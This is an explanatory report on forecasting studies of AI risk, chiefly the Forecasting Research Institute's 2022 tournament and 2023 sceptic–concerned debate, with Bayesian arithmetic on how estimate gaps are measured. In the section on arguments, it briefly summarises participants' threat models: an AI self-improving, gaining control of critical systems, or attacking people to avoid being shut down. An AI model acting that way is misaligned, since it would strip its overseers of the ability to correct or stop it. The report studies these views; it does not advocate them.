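# Did large language models narrow the gap between argument-driven and base-rate estimates of AI risk?

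## The claim, the groups and how a narrowing gap is measured

An AI risk estimate is the probability a person gives to advanced artificial intelligence causing a disaster before some date, most often 2100. Forecasting studies usually cover one of two disasters. In an AI catastrophe, more than 10% of the people alive die within five years because of AI. In AI extinction, AI reduces the human population below 5,000. Careful people who have read the same material give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict, documented this disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release.

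Part of the split follows a difference in method. Base-rate reasoning, or the outside view, means estimating an event's probability from how often similar events have happened. For example, a forecaster might assume that a typical mammal species lasts a million years, which gives it about a 0.008% chance of dying out in any 75-year period. The forecaster might then raise that figure somewhat for humans because no other mammal builds computers.

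An argument-driven forecaster takes the inside view, basing the estimate mainly on an explicit chain of reasoning about how advanced AI would behave. Such a forecaster might see an 80% chance that people will build AI this century that outperforms them at most work, a 50% chance that this AI will have goals its makers did not intend, and a 50% chance that people will fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of 20%.

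Argument-driven and base-rate methods overlap more than their names suggest. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate that FRI ran in April and May 2023 between eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. That is also a base rate, but it uses a different reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster counts as similar. Frequencies alone can't settle which class AI belongs in, so forecasters have to argue for one.

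### Who stands in for each method

Surveys seldom record how respondents reason, so anyone comparing the two methods ends up comparing groups of people. Superforecasters, identified in earlier tournaments as unusually accurate on short-run questions about world events, stand in for base-rate reasoning. "Concerned" experts (AI safety researchers and other specialists who worry about AI) stand in for argument-driven forecasting.

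Both substitutions are imprecise. Superforecasters earned the name by forecasting accurately, and there are several ways to forecast elections and wars accurately. Their record also covers short horizons. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a forecasting competition in which questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Eight months before ChatGPT's release, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

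FRI grouped people in the 2023 debate by their answers. For the sceptical group, it invited people who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales; nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It sought concerned participants it expected to answer above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. Several of these recruits had public records of accurate short-run forecasting. The two groups are therefore hard to treat as representing two methods, since there were domain experts among the sceptics and proven forecasters among the concerned.

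The groups also differ in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk has long been a leading concern. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament's report, which Vasco Grilo quotes in a comment under Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

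Still, the proxies have some support. In the 2023 debate, the concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help anyone forecast, though they would update on real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues offer this contrast as an observation from the discussions and leave a detailed analysis of worldviews outside their project, so it is only a reason to take the proxies seriously.

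### The claim

This report uses the dates of three OpenAI releases. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The first reasoning models, which are large language models trained to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering, followed in September 2024.

The claim under test has three parts:

1. Base-rate reasoners raised their estimates of AI risk after ChatGPT and the reasoning models.
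2. Argument-driven forecasters did not, having expected progress of roughly this kind.
3. The gap between them therefore shrank.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, described something close to the first part in a May 2023 essay. When a new frontier model comes out, people play with it, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. He thought this reaction was partly reasonable and partly a mistake, for reasons that depend on the arithmetic below.

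The claim is often paired with an explanation called the disposition hypothesis, which holds that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from stable differences in how much people trust abstract argument. On this view, some people took the argument seriously in advance, while others had to see working systems first. Other explanations could also account for this pattern, but we first need to establish that the pattern exists.

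A narrower gap also would not show that either camp is near the truth. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that people tend to assume the right answer lies somewhere between the two groups, but that nobody knows whether it does.

### Points, ratios and odds

Whether a gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it. In a hypothetical example, a sceptic puts the risk at 0.2%, a worrier puts it at 20%, and both see the same evidence.

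Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Write H for the hypothesis (here, AI catastrophe by 2100) and E for the evidence. The rule is then:

odds of H after seeing E = likelihood ratio × odds of H before

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not H), or how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose both people judge the new language models five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The sceptic's odds go from 1:499 to 5:499, a probability of about 1%. The worrier's odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%.

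| | Sceptic | Worrier | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2% | 20% | 19.8 | 100 | 125 |
| Both update by a factor of 5 | 1.0% | 55.6% | 54.6 | 56 | 125 |
| Only the sceptic updates | 1.0% | 20% | 19.0 | 20 | 25 |

These two people have learned the same thing from the same event, but whether their disagreement has grown or shrunk depends on how it is measured. It has nearly tripled in percentage points, nearly halved as a ratio of probabilities, and stayed the same as a ratio of odds.

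In the last row, as in the three-part claim, the sceptic's estimate changes and the worrier's does not. The gap shrinks on every measure, but by very different amounts. The ratio of odds falls by four fifths, while the gap in percentage points falls only from 19.8 to 19.0.

Karger declined, for practical reasons, to choose between ratios and percentage points. If a government multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage, however small both figures are. If the aim is to push a risk below some threshold, say 5%, the absolute level matters more. Odds have an advantage for studying how people respond to evidence, because people who interpret shared evidence in the same way keep the same ratio of odds. When that ratio falls, either they saw different evidence or they disagreed about what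 it meant, and the disposition hypothesis is about that disagreement.

### How far a coherent forecaster can move

Argument-driven forecasters could reasonably have left their estimates of AI risk unchanged when GPT-4 arrived if they had already expected a model like it.

The probability that two things both happen can never exceed the probability of either one alone, so P(H and E) ≤ P(H). Dividing both sides by P(E) turns the left side into the probability of H given E:

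P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the worrier, who puts the risk at 20%, had given an 80% chance to models as capable as GPT-4 appearing by 2023. When they appear, her estimate can rise to at most 20/80, or 25%. She cannot make the fivefold update in the table, which would take her to 56%, unless she had given their appearance a chance of at most 36%.

Even 25% is an extreme case, because it requires that she would have dropped to zero had the models failed to appear. A more natural pair of responses would be a rise to 22% if they appear and a fall to 12% if they do not, which also averages to 20% (0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 = 20). Under the general principle, which forecasters call conservation of expected evidence, a person's present probability must equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

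So a worrier who stays at 20% through 2023 may be consistent, or she may be stubborn. To tell which, it would help to know whether she put that 80% on record beforehand and whether she would have lowered her estimate if progress had stalled. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried researcher say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That violates Bayes' rule, because if the arrival of a capability would have raised an estimate, its absence must lower it.

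The sceptic's estimate can rise by a larger proportion. Suppose he started at 0.2% and gave the same models only a 10% chance of arriving. Their arrival can then raise his estimate to at most 2%, a tenfold increase, while the worrier's can rise by at most a quarter, from 20% to 25%. If both go to their limits, the ratio of their odds falls from 125 to about 16, but the gap in percentage points widens from 19.8 to 23. This can happen even if both trust argument equally, as long as one expected the models and the other did not.

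Carlsmith states the same limit as a rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever rise x-fold. Someone at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies the rule to a sceptic's published figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds that number should think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that lifts it above 0.2%. A sceptic who thought a model this impressive was more likely than not to arrive can at most double his estimate when it does. If he instead goes from 0.1% to 1% after seeing a model he calls right on trend, either his old number did not reflect what he believed or his new one is an overreaction. Carlsmith suspects the old number is the problem in many cases, including his own, and thinks people should admit the error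 and move on.

A rise in someone's risk estimate can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers. People in a boat going down a river think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after one mile. They will probably see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they still expect to live. A sceptic who thinks advanced AI is probable and its danger small is in a similar position. He should expect to become somewhat more worried as AI progress continues, and then less worried if the systems turn out to be harmless.

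However, the foreseeable part of the rise is small, a factor of 1.25 in the boat example. The passengers also can't be sure of it. *Predictability of future credence changes* (Pruss, 2023) notes a proof that someone who updates by Bayes' rule at separate moments can never be certain that their probability will at some point be higher than it is now. A slow climb over years is compatible with all of this. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, an essay on the same principle, objects to people who see a friend's estimate of AI risk creep upwards and tell the friend to jump straight to the end of the trend.

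### The date and the danger

The boat example already contains a distinction that public discussion of AI risk often loses. A forecaster's timeline, the date by which she expects a stated level of AI capability, is one quantity. The probability that such AI causes catastrophe is another. For any date T they combine as follows:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given advanced AI by T)

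The formula leaves out disasters from weaker systems, which a fuller version would add as another term. Its last factor is a conditional forecast, the probability a person gives to one event assuming another has happened.

Splitting an estimate this way can expose an inconsistency in the forecaster's views. Carlsmith's report gave a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. This implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe even when confronted with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He soon decided that he would be much more worried than that, and that 5% was too low.

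The invented sceptic's risk estimate can be split into two parts. In 2022 he puts a 40% chance on advanced AI by 2100 and a 0.5% chance on catastrophe if it comes, which gives a risk of 0.2%. ChatGPT and its successors then convince him that advanced AI is coming, so he raises the first figure to 90%, and his risk estimate rises to 0.45%. Even if he were certain that advanced AI was coming, his estimate would reach only 0.5%. If he gives 2% in a later survey, he must also have raised his estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe.

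The worrier of 2022 gives a 90% chance of advanced AI by 2100 and a 22% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for a total risk of about 20%. Her timeline can shorten by decades with hardly any effect on this total, because the 90% can rise by at most 10 points. But if her probability of advanced AI by 2050 rises from 50% to 85%, her risk by 2050 rises from 11% to about 19%. Whether her risk estimate appears to have changed after ChatGPT therefore depends on which year the survey asked about.

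The two factors can also influence each other. Someone who thinks rushed development is more dangerous than slow development will raise their conditional estimate as the expected date gets closer. A forecaster's conditional estimates from 2022 and 2026 may therefore differ even if their view of the underlying problem has not changed. Still, a base-rate reasoner who has changed only their timelines has not moved in the way the claim describes.

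### How a gap can narrow on paper

An average estimate can rise or fall between two surveys without anyone changing their mind, though the most common misreading is that people did. A panel asks the same people again, but a repeated cross-section draws a new sample each time, so the mix of people can shift. Suppose half of a population puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 21%. A sample that reflects this population has a mean of 11%. If the next year's sample draws 70% from the low group and 30% from the high group, the mean drops to 7% and the median is 1%, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

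Who agrees to take part matters for the same reason. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's experts were in many ways a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on a forecasting exercise. The most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and expected not to enjoy the questions. Both kinds of absence would make the recorded gap smaller than the real one, though Karger doubted that the absence of worried specialists had much effect, since the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies.

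Surveying the same panel each time avoids the problem of fresh samples, but people can still drop out. Many more experts than superforecasters left the XPT before it ended. Karger called this a big problem for studying how beliefs changed during the tournament, but a smaller one for the overall forecast levels, because those who stayed changed their forecasts little. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, faces the same problem over a longer period. The safe approach is to compare only the people who answered both times.

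Changing a question's wording can affect the measured gap as much as changing the sample. In the 2023 debate, the main question was about existential catastrophe, roughly extinction or a collapse without recovery. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median for that was 1%, about ten times their figure for the main question, and the concerned group's median was 32%. The concerned group's median was therefore about 200 times the sceptics' on the main question, but 32 times on the other. If one survey asked the first question and a later survey asked the second, the gap would appear to narrow sharply even if neither group had changed its mind.

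People may interpret even a fixed wording differently. Reducing humanity to 5,000 people requires the death of about 99.99994% of it, but in a comment on Morris's post Grilo guesses that many forecasters who answer the extinction question have in mind something more like 99% or 99.99%. The word "probability" can also be read in more than one way. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one of its six sides and might have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if you are asked how confident you should be that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if you are asked whether one could. CSET makes the point because uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance. Two people with identical knowledge of the die can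 report 17% and 67%, and some of the gap between sceptics and worriers may arise in the same way.

The choice of average also affects whether the sceptics appear to have become more or less worried. Over the eight weeks of the 2023 debate, their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The highest forecast in the group was 3% at the start and 2% at the end. Among eleven people, a one-point drop by a single person lowers the mean by 0.09 points, enough to account for the whole fall. That drop would not affect the median, but in a group this small the median is sensitive to the middle person's forecast.

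The hardest problem concerns probabilities below 1%, where superforecasters' answers on AI extinction tend to lie. Most people have little feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. Morris says people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overestimate it once asked to think about it. The format of the question may also distort answers. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the XPT's results, one reader suggests that 0.1% feels low while one in a thousand feels high. Another reports the opposite intuition and proposes an experiment.

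In one relevant experiment, FRI asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online, for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, within the range of the experts and superforecasters. The researchers then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, although the researchers had given them no new facts about AI.

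Karger did not assume the lower number was correct. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list and found that several respondents were choosing the lowest figure on offer, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely". But a point of comparison can help. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of death by lightning is about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the one in 50,000 he remembered.

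As of that interview, in September 2024, FRI had not tried the list of unlikely events on superforecasters or experts, whose answers may be steadier than the public's. Until somebody does, small changes in very low estimates deserve suspicion. If the superforecaster median rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the odds triple, which is a large step towards the worriers on the most informative measure. But a few people rounding their answers differently could account for the whole change.

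## 2022: the estimates before ChatGPT

The XPT is the fullest record of what both groups believed before ChatGPT. Its 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released the chatbot. Accounts differ on how many belonged to each group. Hadshar, in a post written jointly with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The two totals were almost certainly swapped, which would mean there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists, and these are the "AI experts" whose estimates appear below.

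### How the tournament worked

To find experts, FRI wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and FRI chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each field, so it chose more for AI than for climate change. It approached many superforecasters personally and others through a forum they share.

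The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from various fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised again.

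Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and FRI paid the winners.

Paying forecasters for accuracy is harder when a question closes in 2100. For short-run questions, FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule designed to reward people for reporting the probability they believe. For long-run questions, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Those who came closest scored best. Predicting the answers of a well-informed group is meant to make people think hard about the truth. As an example of how this can fail, Karger told Rodriguez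 and Harris that someone paid to guess a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might just say 50%.

FRI had some evidence that the method works. In an earlier experiment, its researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three forecasting groups. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. However, that experiment used short-run questions whose answers soon became known. In the XPT, participants had no reward for their own long-run forecasts, which are the figures FRI mainly reports.

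### What the two groups expected

Hadshar gives these medians for AI risk:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For catastrophe by 2100, the gap was about 10 percentage points, and the experts' odds were about six times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2100, the gap was only 2.6 points, but the experts' odds were about eight times as high. These numbers are the baseline for judging whether the gap later narrowed. The medians for extinction from any cause, 6% and 1%, are sometimes mistakenly given as the AI extinction estimates, including in one passage of Karger's interview.

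The ratios are much larger for earlier dates. The experts' estimate of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but the superforecasters' estimate was one in a million, and answers are least reliable for probabilities that small. The ratio would also shrink at longer horizons if the experts expected dangerous AI sooner than the superforecasters did.

The experts expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than the superforecasters did, but not by much. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system meeting a long list of capabilities was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. For AI writing three *New York Times* bestsellers, the dates were 2050 and 2038. The groups barely differed on how AI would score by 2030 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

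The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people who gave the lower figure may have expected society to absorb new capabilities gradually and under regulation. Gradual, regulated adoption would reduce the danger as well as the growth.

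So the groups differed mostly on the second factor in the previous section's formula, the chance of disaster once advanced AI exists. A survey that FRI ran after the tournament supports this, with some complications. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or would transform the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100, compared with their median of 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. The AI experts who replied gave a median of 6%, compared with 2% in the tournament. Assuming AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the groups' medians from about nine to six, which leaves most of the disagreement in place.

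The wording makes the rise within each group hard to interpret. The later question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the tournament medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields. Someone who read the question literally may have thought AGI would add almost nothing to the total risk. FRI also ran this survey in the months after the tournament, so some respondents may have already tried ChatGPT.

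The superforecasters didn't dismiss AI either. They thought it was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe (2.13% against 4%). Both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The exception was that, in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these problems.

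### Agreement where there is a record

Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger had thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. If that were the whole explanation, they should have given higher figures for asteroids too.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes the same pattern elsewhere in the results. The groups also largely agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, both of which forecasters can extrapolate from the past. They diverged on AI and other events without precedent. For example, nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, some seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%.

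This fits the idea that the groups reason differently when no good base rate is available, but it doesn't show that one group trusts abstract argument more. Geologists and astronomers have estimated the frequency of impacts from millions of years of evidence, and anyone can look up their estimates. That leaves little to argue about, so even people who treat arguments very differently would agree. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks.

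### The arguments

Each team wrote a summary of its discussions, and Hadshar collected the main arguments. Sceptics of rapid progress thought that AI models might stop improving regularly with more data and computing power, as scaling laws describe, and that further breakthroughs would then be needed. They also noted that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Their opponents answered that recent progress had been faster than predicted.

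The sceptics thought extinction would be very difficult to cause, even with advanced AI. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from the effort of hunting them down, and that humans would fight back. The worried side listed possible means of extinction, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might improve itself until it found other means, and that it might need to succeed only once.

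Sceptics doubted that AI systems would have a motive to harm people, since they would have no ill will and might look for resources in space. The other side replied that a system without ill will could still attack people to avoid being shut down, or use up resources they need to live. The two sides also disagreed about whether people would hand AI control of critical systems. Sceptics expected caution and regulation to prevent it, while the other side expected the efficiency gains to be too tempting.

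The sceptics used both explicit arguments and base rates. Some of their arguments were about as far from a base rate as the arguments for worry. For example, the claim that an AI wouldn't bother to pursue people on remote islands is an explicit argument about how advanced AI would behave. But the sceptics also took an outside view when they cited the poor record of AI forecasts.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, took part in the debate and wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had ended in disappointment before. They pointed to the internet and other technologies that had affected economic growth less than people predicted. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a mystery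 how an AI could understand causality. He directed that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of cause and effect.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. The tournament's organisers did not think the superforecasters' doubts came mainly from expecting technical progress to slow, because the groups' test-score forecasts were similar. McCluskey thought both could be true, since people might expect the same scores but disagree about whether those scores indicated general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks. If he was right, a system that could handle many different tasks in ordinary conversation might change a superforecaster's mind.

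### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported large disagreements and minimal convergence after four months of discussion. The clearest movement was on AI extinction by 2100, where the AI experts' median fell from 6% at the first stage to 3% at the end, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8. The experts accounted for all of the narrowing, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them.

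Karger put little weight even on this change. It was statistically significant assuming the forecasts were independent, but he thought too many other things were happening to trust that result. Persuasion might explain the change, or news during the tournament might have reassured the experts. Dropout could also have contributed. According to a commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

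Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, so people weighing evidence by Bayes' rule should have changed each other's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers later offered a psychological explanation for why this didn't happen (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They think the stalemate makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely where no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

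The AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole, and AI extinction at 0.24%. This favours the lower estimates if people who predict others well also predict events well, but there were only five experts in this group. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

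Participants had more ordinary explanations. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. That person's teammates appeared as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

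These complaints matter for the disposition hypothesis. Continued disagreement is much stronger evidence of a deep difference in how two people reason if they have argued thoroughly than if they have exchanged a few hurried notes.

Karger accepted part of this criticism. He had followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Next time he would ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. But he told Rodriguez and Harris that one can always say participants should have spent longer, and he believed the XPT had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks.

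### Who the experts were

McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so this is weak evidence about the whole group. Still, the "AI experts" did not have to be people who build AI systems, because FRI's criteria also admitted people who had published on AI's risks.

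The more serious worry is that the sample contained too many people who already feared AI. The experts' ties to effective altruism are one reason to think so. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that the specialists who joined might also be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity, because a long forecasting tournament is a natural hobby for a superforecaster but an odd use of time for a busy specialist. The commenter proposed checking this by giving all participants a personality test.

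Karger agreed that the experts had more links to effective altruism, and were perhaps younger, than the people most readers would picture. He would have preferred to list, say, 2,000 specialists by a fixed rule and sample from it, as Katja Grace's surveys do with people who have published computer science papers. The match with earlier studies reassured him, but those studies may have had similar volunteers. The 12% and 3% are best read as the views of about 30 interested specialists, not of AI researchers in general.

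Results on the short-run questions have not shown which group to trust on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress. Its analysis in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

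In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, FRI asked a few XPT forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mostly did not. Alexander was not surprised, because he thought the main news since 2022 was that AI might come sooner, and most participants had already expected AGI by 2100. He doubted that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% would worry much about having less time to make AI safe.

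## 2023: sceptics and worriers debate for eight weeks after GPT-4

The XPT's two groups were still far apart after four months of comment threads, but a better-organised debate might have brought them closer. FRI tried such a debate in 2023, with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The peer-reviewed version of their study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

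The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their risk estimates. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

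The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI's definition covers human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. One sceptic worked out that an economy that small would mean the death of about 85% of humanity or more, and lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

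### The estimates before and after

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The report's abstract gives the final medians, 20% and 0.12%. Karger's 2024 interview gives 25% and 0.1%, which are the starting medians.

The gap fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and the odds ratio fell from about 333 to 208. On both measures, most of the narrowing came from the worriers. Six worriers lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's figure rose only because they corrected a typing error. This pattern differs from the claim under test, in which the sceptics rise towards worriers who stay where they are.

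The debate explains only part of the fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were responding to AI risk better than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had just signed a public statement about the danger. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted that response, they helped lower some concerned participants' forecasts.

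The study can't show how people reacted to GPT-4, because FRI collected the first forecasts after the model's release. All eleven sceptics had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT, but two started this study above 1%. Those two may have become more worried since 2022, or they may have been answering a slightly broader question.

One sceptic raised their forecast by applying conservation of expected evidence. During a call, they estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised that this probably meant the forecast was already too low, and increased it tenfold. After another revision they finished at 0.0001%, or one in a million, which was a hundred times their starting figure.

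FRI considered four explanations for why the groups still disagreed:

1. They had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They had different worldviews, in ways that went beyond AI.

### Whether they understood each other

In a survey at the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's version of its opponents' arguments with what the opponents had written. The two mostly matched. For example, the concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard and that arguments for AI risk had little empirical support. The sceptics knew the concerned group expected companies and governments to have strong incentives to be careless.

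Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that poor engagement or misunderstanding is probably not the main reason for the dispute. They call the evidence for this "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Being able to list an argument is also a fairly low standard for understanding it.

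A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's views also left out that group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

A concerned participant whom FRI calls Teshi (all the names are aliases) thought that sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while many concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five things on either list, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the other method gives about 97%. Both methods use arguments with several steps, but they treat different outcomes as the default.

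### How FRI scored a crux

FRI needed to know which events by 2030 would change the groups' minds, so that it could test whether they disagreed about the near future. Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions meant to take about an hour each. Participants estimated the probability of each event, and then the probability of existential catastrophe if the event happened. FRI calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

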